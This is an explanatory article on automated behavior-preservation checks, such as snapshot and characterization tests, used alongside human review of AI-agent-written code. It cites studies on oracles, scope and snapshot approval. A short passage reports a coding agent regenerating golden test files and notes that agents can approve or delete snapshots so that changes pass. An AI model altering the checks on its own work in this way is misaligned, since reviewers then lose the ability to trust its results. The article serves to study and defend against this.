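# Automated behavior-preservation checks as a partial substitute for human review of AI-written code

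## What these checks do and what human review does

A behavior-preservation check is an automatic test or proof that a changed program behaves as it did before. Programmers have long used such checks to catch their own mistakes. After reorganizing a piece of code, they run the tests and learn within minutes whether its visible behavior has changed. The checks have become more important because AI agents (language models that edit files, run commands and submit finished changes with little supervision) now write a growing share of software. Customarily, a person reads each of those changes before it is accepted. If a machine can show that the program still behaves the same way, part of that reading may be unnecessary.

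Organizations disagree sharply about how much human review AI-written code needs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes both extremes. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that no human may review the code, while guidelines from OWASP, a software security organization, and the Debian operating system project require human review of every change. Most teams fall somewhere in between, and they need to know exactly what an automated check can establish.

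### A bill split three ways

Even a small Python function shows the difficulty. It takes an amount in cents and a number of people, and returns a list of what each person owes.

```python
def split(total, n):
    base = total // n
    extra = total % n
    return [base+1]*extra + [base]*(n-extra)
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down to a whole number, and `%` gives the remainder. For 100 cents and three people, `base` is 33 and `extra` is 1. Multiplying a list by a number repeats it, so the function returns one share of 34 and two of 33.

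Suppose an agent, asked to tidy the code, submits this:

```python
def split(total, n):
    base = int(total / n)
    extra = total - base*n
    return [base+1]*extra + [base]*(n-extra)
```

Here `int` drops the fraction from an ordinary division, and a subtraction recovers the remainder. For 100 cents, 33.33 becomes 33, one cent is left over, and the shares are still 34, 33 and 33. A hurried reader would probably approve this version.

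Then the restaurant refunds the bill, so `total` is -100. Rounding down and dropping the fraction give the same result for positive numbers but can differ for negative ones. The old code rounds -33.33 down to -34, finds a remainder of 2, and returns [-33, -33, -34], which adds up to -100. The new code drops the fraction and gets -33, which makes `extra` equal to -1 and `n-extra` equal to 4. Python treats a list repeated -1 times as an empty list and raises no error. The function therefore returns four shares of -33 for three people, refunding 132 cents instead of 100.

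| Call | Old version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| `split(100, 3)` | [34, 33, 33] | [34, 33, 33] |
| `split(-99, 3)` | [-33, -33, -33] | [-33, -33, -33] |
| `split(-100, 3)` | [-33, -33, -34] | [-33, -33, -33, -33] |
| `split(-101, 3)` | [-33, -34, -34] | [-33, -33, -33, -33, -33] |

An unintended and unwanted change in behavior like this is called a regression. Even a tester who remembers to try refunds could easily miss it, because the two versions give the same result whenever the refund divides evenly, as -99 does.

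### Tests and oracles

Testing a program means giving it something and watching what it does. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls anything that can influence the program a stimulus and anything a tester can observe a response. Stimuli include configuration settings and database contents as well as typed input, and responses include running time and power consumption as well as printed output.

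A test oracle, in their definition, is a partial function from sequences of stimuli and responses to true (the behavior is accepted) or false (it is rejected). "Partial" means that the oracle may give no answer for some sequences. For example, if the only oracle for `split` is a note that 100 cents among three people gives 34, 33 and 33, it settles that one call and leaves every other call undecided. A rule, another program, a recorded output or a person can all be oracles if they decide whether a program's observed behavior is acceptable.

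William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. Generating inputs is easier, and a tool can call `split` with a huge number of random totals without anyone's help. Researchers had worked on automatic input generation for nearly four decades by the time of the survey. But a generated input doesn't come with the correct answer, so something still has to decide whether each returned list is right. Elaine Weyuker pointed out that this difficulty is inherent in some programs, since nobody would have written them if the correct answer were already known.

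Barr and colleagues classify oracles by where their verdicts come from. A specified oracle uses a written statement of what the program should do. In the refund bug, the rule "return n shares that add up to the total" would reject four shares of -33, provided someone had written the rule down. An implicit oracle checks for things that are wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. The agent's version doesn't crash on -100, so a crash detector accepts it. A derived oracle uses another artifact, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and a comparison with the old `split` exposes the fault. When none of these oracles is available, a person has to judge the output. According to Barr and colleagues, this was still the case for most testing in industry when they wrote.

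### False passes and false alarms

To say that an oracle is wrong, we need something to compare it with. Barr and colleagues use an imaginary oracle, the ground truth G, which gives the right answer for every behavior. Nobody has G except for the most trivial programs, but we can use it to state two definitions. In these, D(a) means "the oracle D accepts behavior a".

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), which means that it accepts only correct behavior.
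- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), which means that it accepts all correct behavior.

An oracle can be sound simply by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything, but neither kind is useful. Barr and colleagues consider it impossible in general for an oracle to be both sound and complete.

When someone is deciding whether to accept a code change, the ground truth can be whether the change is free of regressions, which is a narrower question than whether the program is correct. A failure of soundness is then a false pass, where the check accepts a change that contains a regression, and a failure of completeness is a false alarm, where it rejects an acceptable change. For the bill splitter, a false pass means paying out money that nobody is owed, while a false alarm means a programmer has to spend time investigating.

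Doug Hoffman argued in 1998 that testers can't entirely avoid passing broken programs or failing working ones, because no one can fully describe the state of a computer before and after a test. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts the argument with two cases. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours is broken, yet it passes a test that checks only the number. A network printer that misses a one-minute deadline because another computer sent a long document first is working correctly, yet it fails. A tester could also inspect the memory, the hard disk, the printer and any outgoing email, but each inspection can change the machine's state, so the next one examines a slightly different system.

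A false pass can also happen when the oracle is sound. Comparing the agent's `split` with the old one gives the right verdict on -100, but only if somebody runs -100. Soundness applies only to verdicts on behavior that someone has observed, while a decision to accept a change covers every bill and refund the program will ever handle. The choice of inputs therefore needs as much scrutiny as the source of the answers. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output, and what validates that expectation. The label "AI-generated test" does not distinguish a test in which a language model invented only the inputs, with an existing program supplying the answers, from one in which the model guessed the answers too.

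### The old program as the standard

Behavior-preservation checks get around the oracle problem by treating the behavior of the reference version, the program as it was before the change, as correct. Barr and colleagues observe that all regression testing relies on this assumption, which usually goes unstated.

The old code is a useful reference because written specifications are scarce and quickly fall out of date. The old `split` gives an answer for every total and number of people for which it runs, including cases its author never considered. Reviewers can run it to see how it divides a refund of 101 cents among three people, without having to work out the answer in advance.

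A pass means only that no difference was seen in the effects someone observed, on the inputs someone tried. Liang and colleagues note that, for AI-written code, passing tests doesn't by itself establish that two programs behave the same. Michael Bolton, writing at DevelopSense, compares a passing test to seeing one more white swan, which supports the theory that all swans are white but can't prove it. A mathematical proof that two versions agree on every input would remove this doubt, but it would still show only that the new program matches the old one, including any faults in the old one.

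The old bill splitter arguably has a fault. When three people split 100 cents, the first in the list pays 34 and the last pays 33. When the restaurant refunds the full amount, the old code returns [-33, -33, -34], so the first person gets back 33 cents and the last gets 34. The bill and the refund cancel out overall, but the first person ends up a cent short and the last a cent ahead. Perhaps nobody ever decided that this should happen. A check against the reference version protects it anyway. An agent that leaves the quirk alone passes, and an agent that repairs it sets off a false alarm. (The preserved quirk doesn't count as a false pass, since nothing has regressed. It simply lies outside the question the check was built to answer.)

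The assumption also has a limited range. Barr and colleagues reason that if the desired behavior stays the same from one version to the next, the oracle for the old version can serve for the new one. A new feature needs an addition to the oracle, because the old program has no corresponding behavior to compare against. A changed requirement is harder to handle because the old program still produces output for the affected inputs, but that output is now wrong. The reference version is therefore most useful when an agent has reorganized code without intending to change its visible behavior.

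### What a reviewer is asked to judge

In code review, one or more people other than the author read a proposed change, usually packaged as a "pull request", and approve it, reject it or ask for revisions. Google reviews nearly every change this way and requires three kinds of approval. One engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that area of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there and considers whether the team can maintain it. Someone trained in the conventions of the programming language confirms that the code follows them. One person often fills all three roles.

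The checklist in Apache's *What's a code review for?* begins with an earlier question, whether it makes sense to fix the bug or add the feature at all. The next items are whether the change solves its problem, causes undesirable behavior, and protects passwords and financial information. Together, the two accounts cover five questions, and a behavior-preservation check addresses one of them.

| What the reviewer judges | The question for the agent's `split` | Does the check address it? |
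|---|---|---|
| Is the change wanted? | Did `//` and `%` need replacing at all? | No |
| Does it work? | The aim was tidier code. Is this tidier? | No |
| Does it break anything? | Do bills and refunds come out as before? | Yes, for the inputs and effects compared |
| Is it safe? | Could a caller exploit it to extract money? | No, although some new dangers show up as differences |
| Can others maintain it? | Will the next programmer see that `extra` must not be negative? | No |

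The row on safety needs a qualification, because comparing the old and new code can't reveal a weakness that both versions share. Someone could use the refund error to extract money, and a comparison on the right input would reveal it, but only because the old code didn't have the same error.

Much of the purpose of code review also lies outside the middle row. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers why they review code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44%, and improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness was the top reason for 39%. Others ranked finding a better solution, spreading knowledge, or keeping the team aware of changes first. Even a flawless preservation check would cover only part of the goal of finding defects, because defects include mistakes in entirely new behavior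 as well as regressions.

Machines have nevertheless already made the most headway on that part. Google reports that automated tests and static analysis (tools that inspect code without running it) have reduced its dependence on human reviewers for checking correctness. The company gives more weight to whether a change is understandable and will still make sense as the codebase grows. Using machines to find more of the regressions would continue an existing trend. The other benefits of review need more thought, because some of them require a person to read the code. For example, a programmer who never opens the agent's `split` doesn't learn from it how the company divides a bill, whatever the check reports.

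### Why replace part of review now

The pressure on human review comes from the volume of code. In November 2026 Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …*, reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Of the respondents, 45% said that code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and gains if people believe that human reviewers can't keep up, so the 45% is better read as a sign of opinion than as a measurement.

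Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company; three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Sixty percent said oversized changes had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. These too are impressions, but Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) cites counts from Meta. Over a year, the significant lines of code in each change that a person submitted rose by 106%, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than their peers but did not release correspondingly more software,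 because the later steps still depended on people.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said that their organization relies on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. But Newman and colleagues found no sign that AI review reduces developers' review load. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that overload leads people to use the tools, so this difference isn't evidence that the tools make things worse. Most users did say that AI had made their reviews faster and better. An AI reviewer reads the agent's `split` and gives an opinion, which may be mistaken in the same way as a human reader's. A behavior-preservation check instead runs both versions on -100 and gets three shares from one and four from the other.

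Human reviewers are already moving toward the questions that such a comparison leaves open. In the same study, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 56% said they spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem. Reviewers still miss regressions. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but also damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in. Running the old and new versions on ordinary mailboxes might well have caught the regression, if someone had thought to include the ordinary mail view among the behaviors to preserve.

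## Deciding what must stay the same

Before an agent starts work, someone has to decide which behavior it must not change. "The program still behaves the same way" is too vague for a machine to test. Even the two versions of `split` do different arithmetic and take slightly different amounts of time. A check can instead test agreement within a scope, meaning that the effects someone has chosen to observe match for every input in a stated domain, under stated running conditions.

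> For every input x in the domain, observe(old(x)) = observe(new(x)).

Here `observe` keeps only the effects that matter, and the equals sign stands for the team's chosen comparison, which may be looser than an exact match. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of this form. Its running conditions cover anything outside the program, such as files, databases and clocks, along with limits on time. An input includes the relevant starting state as well as the arguments, so a program that reads stored data has a different input when the store is empty.

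Whether a change preserves behavior can depend entirely on the conditions the code runs under. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another with `/` rounded the answer down, so the agent's `split` would have matched the old one on every refund. In Python 3, the same code produces the refund error.

Kachroo and colleagues require the scope to be fixed independently of the comparison, so nobody can adjust it after seeing a difference. Otherwise, anyone who wants a code change accepted could declare every difference out of scope, and the check would never fail.

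### Which inputs count

If the restaurant never sends refunds through `split`, the agent's rewrite is acceptable, because it gives the same shares as the old code for every bill up to about 90 trillion dollars. (Above that, ordinary division is not precise enough, and three people splitting 10^17 cents get four shares.) If the restaurant does send refunds through it, the rewrite is a serious error.

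The code doesn't show which of these is true. The function accepts negative totals, but so do many functions whose programmers never considered them. The answer depends on how the restaurant's payment system handles refunds, so somebody has to check. A log of past calls helps, but it can't rule out a kind of refund that hasn't happened yet.

A check that tries every input the function accepts will also reject changes over differences that can't affect anyone. For example, when the inputs are 100 cents and -3 people, the old code returns an empty list and the agent's code returns [-32]. Neither answer is right, because money can't be split among a negative number of people.

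*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much trouble such inputs cause. The study used programming contest problems, whose written statements specify which inputs are allowed. A language model generated test inputs, and one accepted solution supplied the expected outputs. The researchers then ran the chosen tests on other accepted solutions and removed any test on which a solution failed or gave a different output.

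Two doctoral students examined 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing where they came from. By their joint verdicts, weighted to represent all the rejected inputs, about 94% of the inputs broke the rules of the problem and 3.6% were valid. The invalid inputs had made the tests look much better than they were. The share of faulty programs caught had seemed to rise by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points when the model's inputs were altered automatically. After the researchers removed the disputed tests, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.2.

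An existing program will return outputs for many invalid inputs, and those outputs aren't worth preserving. But a difference between two versions' outputs doesn't prove that the input is invalid, as the 3.6% shows. The two versions of `split` return different results for -100 and for -3 people, and only someone who knows what the function is for can tell that the first difference matters.

### Which effects count

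Comparing return values can miss many changes in behavior. A function may return the right list and also write to a file, send a network request, add a line to a log, or alter data that other parts of the program use. Suppose an agent speeds up `split` by storing each result and returning the same list object whenever the same bill comes up again. The function returns the right shares when tested on its own. But if the calling code adds a tip to the first person's share, it alters the stored list, and the next table with the same bill is charged the first table's tip.

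Kachroo and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent's fix to Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's function and the human developers' function both return nothing, but the human version clears all the relevant stored data, while the agent's clears only the data for the default database.

Researchers differ on which behavior must stay the same. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) counts what a program's clients (the people or code using it) can observe and leaves out internal details. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) explicitly adds timing and synchronization (how parts of a program that run at the same time wait for each other).

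Running time and memory use nearly always differ a little between versions, so setting a limit is usually more practical than requiring a match. For `split`, the requirement might be that every call finishes within a tenth of a second. Security sometimes calls for a stricter requirement. If a program checks a secret one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with a correct beginning. An attacker who measures the delays may be able to work out the secret piece by piece. Python provides `hmac.compare_digest` to prevent this. If an agent replaces it with a plain `==`, the answer to every guess stays the same, so comparing return values won't reveal the new weakness.

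For more ordinary effects, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful checklist. The researchers removed the bodies of functions in real projects, asked agents to rewrite them from a description, and kept only the versions that passed the projects' tests. A language model then compared each version with the human original and gave it one of ten labels, five of which describe differences in behavior.

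| Label | What differs | How it could happen in `split` |
|---|---|---|
| Input gating | An added or missing check stops the main computation on some inputs | Negative totals now raise an error |
| Silent fallback | The code quietly substitutes other data and carries on | A bill for zero people becomes a bill for one |
| Error handling | The code raises, catches or passes on errors differently | A caller expecting `ZeroDivisionError` gets `ValueError` |
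| Return shape | The result has a different type or structure | A tuple replaces the list |
| External effects | The code changes other data, or its input and output differ | Each call now writes to a log |

Patel and colleagues don't report how often each of the five kinds of divergence occurred. Of 2,517 comparisons, they set aside 364, or about 14%, in which the two versions differed only in appearance or style. The other 86% is an upper limit on how often behavior diverged, because it also includes harmless changes of algorithm, unnecessary edits elsewhere and unfinished functions. The agents also never saw the code they were replacing, and an agent tidying a function it can read should preserve more of its behavior.

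Their next experiment is a reason to include error handling and input checks in the scope. They asked agents to make a further change, starting from either the human code or an agent's version. The agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases, and the researchers analyzed the 405 with complete data. The odds that the human code was the successful starting point were 1.83 times as high where the earlier agent had altered input checks or error handling as where it had not (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

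The researchers also examined 262 cases in which the agent's version had diverged and the second change succeeded only when it started from the human version. A language model judged that the divergence survived the second change in 86% of them and directly caused the failure in 21%. In one case, the original Go function stored the time of a program's latest heartbeat, a signal that the program is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it, and the follow-up test received an empty date.

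Agents may also delete checks that look like clutter. *REFINE* (2026) studied language models that restructure code and tested whether their outputs kept critical `assert` and `fail` calls, which stop a program when something has gone wrong. Only 57.1% of the outputs from each of the three models passed. The test inspected the code without running it, so it can't show how many of the losses changed behavior. The identical figures also suggest that the result may partly reflect how the test counts.

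### How close the match must be

The strictest comparison is byte equality, which requires two outputs to be identical. It is unambiguous, but it rejects many harmless changes. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote code for readability without seeing its tests. Some tests then failed because a model had reworded an error message or returned a `List` where the test required an `ArrayList`. Even the original code failed some tests, apparently because those tests contained hard-coded line breaks that didn't match the researchers' setup. The real faults tended to be in edge cases such as empty input.

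The two versions of `split` differ in this harmless way. Dividing a bill among zero people raises `ZeroDivisionError` in both, but in Python 3.12 the old version's message is "integer division or modulo by zero" and the new one's is "division by zero". Kachroo and colleagues compare error types exactly by default and let each team decide how much of the message to compare.

Another option is to normalize the outputs, which means removing irrelevant differences before comparing them. A check might sort items whose order doesn't matter or delete a report's print time. (Outputs that vary from run to run need further treatment.) Each such rule is safe only if nobody needs the information it discards. Sorting the shares would make [34, 33, 33] equal to [33, 33, 34]. That's fine if the restaurant only needs the amounts, but if its app matches shares to diners by position, the check would miss that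 the extra cent has moved from the first diner to the last.

Numbers with a fractional part often need a tolerance, a maximum difference that the check will ignore. Computers usually store them in binary floating point, which can represent most decimal fractions only approximately, and they round after each operation. Merely regrouping a sum can therefore change the answer:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
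0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)    # 0.6
```

An exact comparison would reject a rewrite that adds the same numbers in a different order. A tolerance of a billionth would accept it and still catch most real mistakes. A loose tolerance is much more dangerous. Suppose a tester decides that a cent either way is unimportant and compares the shares like this:

```python
all(abs(a - b) <= 1 for a, b in zip(old, new))
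```

For the refund of 100 cents, `old` is [-33, -33, -34] and `new` is [-33, -33, -33, -33]. Python's `zip` pairs the items and stops at the end of the shorter list. The three pairs differ by 0, 0 and 1, which the comparison accepts. It never examines the fourth share, so the check misses the regression it was supposed to catch.

A small tolerance can also be wrong if a later step magnifies the difference. Kachroo and colleagues describe two programs that a published benchmark had labeled equivalent. Both add up the first 16 decimal digits of 10 divided by 3. Exact long division gives sixteen 3s, which add up to 48. Floating-point division gives 3.3333333333333335, and the final 5 raises the sum to 50. A check that compared the quotients to within a billionth would miss this difference, but a check that compared the sums would catch it.

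Small differences can also accumulate over many changes. If each version only has to come within a cent of the one before, ten successive rewrites could all pass and leave a share ten cents off. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would expose the drift. `split` works in whole cents, so its check needs no tolerance.

### Behavior that nobody wrote down

Behavior outside the check's scope can change without making the check fail, which is often intended. But sometimes the omitted behavior matters to someone, and no requirement states it either. This is called a specification gap, and it produces false passes even when the check works as designed.

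Existing tests leave a lot of room for such gaps. Kachroo and colleagues examined 331 bug fixes by an agent that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Their AI-based tool flagged 109 as behaving differently from the human developers' fixes. The researchers ran both versions on inputs chosen to expose the difference and confirmed 94 cases, or 28% of the 331. There may be more, since they haven't yet audited the fixes that the tool didn't flag. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a bug can have more than one good solution. But the tests left behavior open in at least these 94 cases, and some unknown share of the differences would matter to users.

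Specification gaps are hard to close in advance because people come to rely on behavior that nobody promised them. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once a system has enough users, somebody depends on each of its observable behaviors.

The network company Cloudflare ran into this in January 2026. It operates 1.1.1.1, a public service for DNS, the system that translates names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses. When a name is an alias for another, the response contains both the alias and the address it leads to. Neuteboom's *What came first* explains that Cloudflare's programmers changed the service to use less memory and that, as a side effect, it sometimes put the aliases after the address instead of before it.

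Most software can handle either order, but a lookup function in glibc, a library common on Linux, reads the records once from top to bottom. If an address comes before the alias that leads to it, the function ignores the address and finds no answer. Users across the internet could no longer look up some names, and three models of Cisco network switch began rebooting repeatedly. Cloudflare declared an incident after the release had reached 90% of its servers, and finished reversing it about an hour and a half later.

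The relevant standard, from 1987, is unclear about the required order. Cloudflare's original code put aliases first, but the company had no test for this because the standard was ambiguous. The change spent four weeks in a testing environment before release, and nobody caught the problem.

Comparing the old and new responses could have revealed the change in record order, but only if the cache contained both expired and unexpired records and the comparison preserved their order. The cache needed both because the order changed when the service combined stored aliases with a newly fetched address. A programmer who believed that the order was irrelevant could easily have sorted the records before comparing them and hidden the difference.

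### Would observing everything help?

One response to Hyrum's law is to observe every effect and require an exact match. Adding an effect to a check can make it reject more changes but never fewer, so false passes never increase and false alarms never decrease.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which effect the check preserves. Requiring the old record order would have prevented Cloudflare's outage, but requiring the old memory use would have blocked the change, which was meant to reduce memory use. A check that required every observable effect to stay the same would accept only the old program.

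False alarms can also let regressions reach users. If nine out of ten alarms concern a reworded message, a busy reviewer will probably dismiss the tenth as well, even if it flags a real regression.

It is probably better to record many effects and reject changes over only a few. A check can list every difference it finds and block a change only when the difference involves an effect named in the scope. If users turn out to depend on another effect, the team can add it to the scope. Neuteboom reports that Cloudflare has done roughly this, since it intends to keep the old record order and has proposed a clarification to the DNS standard.

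The initial set of behaviors to preserve should be larger when the users are numerous or unknown. If only two functions call `split`, a programmer can read both and see what they rely on. Cloudflare can't do that for every device that uses 1.1.1.1, so it has more reason to preserve details that seem unimportant.

### A scope for the bill splitter

Suppose the restaurant does send refunds through `split`, handles no amount above $100,000, and matches shares to diners by position. Refunds then belong in the domain, and the agent's rewrite fails on -100. The order of the shares matters too, so the check will also protect the old code's habit of refunding the first person a cent too little, until someone decides to change it. The whole scope fits in five lines:

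```text
Inputs: total from -10,000,000 to 10,000,000 cents; n from 1 to 100; whole numbers only
Effects: a new list on each call; its values, order, length and types; errors; outside changes
Comparison: exact, with no sorting and no tolerance
Conditions: Python 3.12; every call finishes within 0.1 seconds
Ignored: memory use, and differences in running time below the limit
```

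## Recording current behavior: snapshot tests

The simplest way to check a change against a scope like this is to write down what the old program does before the agent touches it. A snapshot test stores an output of the current program and fails when a later version gives a different one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose inputs from the scope.
2. Run the reference version on them.
3. Store the inputs and outputs in a file alongside the code.
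4. Run the changed version on the same inputs.
5. Compare its outputs with the stored ones.
6. Examine each difference. If it is a regression, repair the code. If it is wanted, approve it by replacing the stored output.

Nobody has to work out the correct answers, because the old program supplies them in step 2. A person has work to do only if the outputs differ in step 6.

The result depends heavily on step 1. Suppose the file for `split` contains a single recorded call:

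```python
assert split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]
```

The agent's faulty rewrite also returns [34, 33, 33], so it passes. A recorded refund would have caught it:

```python
assert split(-100, 3) == [-33, -33, -34]
```

The rewrite returns four shares of -33 here, and the test fails.

### Older names for the same idea

Programmers were recording behavior this way long before AI agents. Michael Feathers (2002) used the term "test covering" for tests that hold a program's behavior fixed while someone changes the code. Feathers later popularized the name "characterization test" and a method for writing one. The programmer first writes a test that is sure to fail, such as `assert split(-101, 3) == None`. The failure message shows that the function returned [-33, -34, -34], and the programmer pastes that list into the test in place of `None`.

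Feathers admits in *Characterization Testing* that recording current behavior feels like cheating, because it skips the question of what the answer should be. But the purpose is to document what the system does, whether or not anyone wants it to do that. As an early-career programmer, Feathers fixed a bug and then heard complaints from users who had come to depend on it.

Other programmers call the stored output a "golden master", and some call the test an "approval test", a name that emphasizes the person's decision in step 6. Understand Legacy Code's *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?* treats all of these as names for the same technique. "Snapshot test" is now the usual name in web development, where tools create and update the stored files automatically.

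### What to store

A snapshot can contain the whole output or only selected parts. Storing everything catches changes that nobody thought to look for. In *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026), one surveyed developer gave the example of a programmer who changes one value, expects a second to change with it, and therefore tests only the second. A full snapshot would show that a third had changed too. Another developer complained that renaming a single style class on a web page breaks every snapshot containing it, including those for tests of something else. The choice of what to store should depend on the scope. The snapshot needs to include any effect named there, and most of the rest can be left out.

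The file format can also discard information. JSON, a common text format for data, writes Python's tuples and lists the same way. If an agent's `split` returned the tuple (34, 33, 33), saving it as JSON would turn it into a list and hide a change that the restaurant's scope forbids. Python's `repr` function, which describes a value as text, writes tuples and lists differently. But no stored text can show whether `split` returned a new list or reused an old one. To check that, a test has to alter one result and call the function again.

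Dates and random identifiers cause the opposite problem, because they differ on every run even when the code hasn't changed. The usual remedy is to replace them with placeholders before storing the output, so that "Receipt 8f3a, printed 19:42" becomes "Receipt ID, printed TIME". If a page mentions several receipts, it is safer to number the placeholders in order of appearance (ID-1, ID-2) and reuse a number when the same identifier appears again. Otherwise the comparison can't detect that the program has attached a payment to the wrong receipt. The Code Whisperer's *Surviving Legacy Code with Golden Master and Sampling* advises against elaborate filtering. Once a few simple text patterns are no longer enough, it may take less time to isolate the relevant function and test its result directly.

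### How many inputs

The restaurant's scope allows about two billion different calls to `split`, too many to store. Codurance's *Testing legacy code with Golden Master* (2012) suggests a few thousand random inputs, generated from a fixed seed so that every run uses the same ones. The Code Whisperer chooses the number of inputs based on how long the tests take and how worrying a mistake would be.

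For `split`, the range of inputs matters more than the number. About 47% of random calls from the full scope expose the refund error, because half the totals are negative and few of those divide evenly. Ten such calls would all miss it only about once in 600 attempts. If the tester had drawn only positive totals, ten thousand calls would still miss it. On the other hand, a fault that affected only a total of zero would almost certainly escape several thousand random calls. It therefore makes sense to add the boundary cases by hand:

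```python
import random

rng = random.Random(7)
calls = [(0, 1), (1, 100), (-1, 100), (100, 3), (-100, 3)]
calls += [(rng.randint(-10_000_000, 10_000_000),
           rng.randint(1, 100)) for _ in range(2000)]
snapshot = {call: repr(split(*call)) for call in calls}
```

The snapshot file is nearly a megabyte. Nobody needs to read it as long as every output matches. But if the restaurant decides to give the extra cent of a refund to the first person instead of the last, about 950 entries will change, and somebody will have to decide whether to approve the changes.

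### Benefits and unread approvals

Fujita and colleagues provide the best measurements of what snapshot tests add. They found 340 popular JavaScript projects that used snapshots with Jest, a common testing tool, and were able to run the tests in 249 of them. In the median project, the tests without snapshots executed 69.9% of the program's statements, and all the tests executed 86.7%.

A test can run a statement without detecting a mistake in it, so the researchers also deliberately put small errors, called seeded faults, into the code. This worked in only 51 projects, where the median share of faults caught was 28.8% without the snapshot tests and 36.5% with them. Snapshot tests alone caught 22.2%, which was not significantly different from the other tests' share. The two kinds mostly caught different faults, which is a good reason to use both. The study doesn't show that snapshots are a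 better use of time than writing more ordinary tests, since adding almost any tests to a project can raise these figures.

The researchers also surveyed 60 developers with experience of snapshot testing. Thirty-two valued how easy the tests are to write, but 17 said the results are hard to review, 13 complained of false alarms, and 10 said it is easy to overlook a problem and approve it. Cruz (2024), in *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice*, found similar complaints in 50 articles, forum discussions and other documents by practitioners. Fragility was the most common complaint, appearing in 14 of the documents.

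These complaints are connected because a test that fails over every reworded label produces many differences, most of them harmless, and a single command can approve them all. An earlier study by some of the 2026 study's researchers found that 8.2% of commits (saved sets of changes) in projects with snapshots updated a snapshot file. Reviewers who see such updates constantly are likely to skim them. The surveys show that developers worry about unread approvals, but nobody seems to have measured how often these let a regression through.

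An agent can approve its own differences even more easily. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of speed improvements by coding agents, found that 85% of the test files that OpenAI's Codex touched were existing files it had modified, and attributes most of those changes to regenerated golden files in one project. A change meant only to make a program faster shouldn't normally alter its output, though there may have been a good reason to regenerate these files. Deleting a snapshot is just as effective as updating it, because Jest then records the new output without comparing it to anything.

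Several habits make careful approval more likely. The documents Cruz reviewed recommend keeping snapshots small, describing what each test is for, and including snapshot changes in code review. Jest can also step through the failures one at a time, so the programmer can update or skip each one. For the 950 changed refunds, a short script could confirm that every new list contains the same shares as the old one in a different order. A reviewer would then need to read only a few examples.

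### When the recording contains a mistake

Suppose nobody recorded anything before the agent rewrote `split`, and someone then asks a language model to write tests for the new version. The model tries a refund, sees the result and writes this:

```python
assert split(-100, 3) == [-33, -33, -33, -33]
```

The test passes, and the regression now looks like a requirement. When someone eventually corrects the function, this test will fail.

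Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often such tests arise. They took 145 pull requests merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries. Treating each merged version as correct, they made 60,780 faulty copies, each with one small error, such as a changed comparison or constant. They discarded the faults that the project's own tests caught. They also discarded any that a language model couldn't detect with a test in eight attempts, since some of those may not have changed the program's behavior.

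For each remaining fault, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and a list of the differences. It never saw the correct version. It wrote a test covering lines that the pull request had changed and had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code. The researchers ran each test on the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests into four classes. The examples below treat the agent's `split` as the faulty code and the old `split` as correct.

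| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | Example | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `split(-100, 3) == [-33, -33, -34]` | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `split(-100, 3) == [-33, -33, -33, -33]` | 8.4% to 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` | 41.4% to 69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `split(100, 3) == [50, 50]` | 15.9% to 37.0% |

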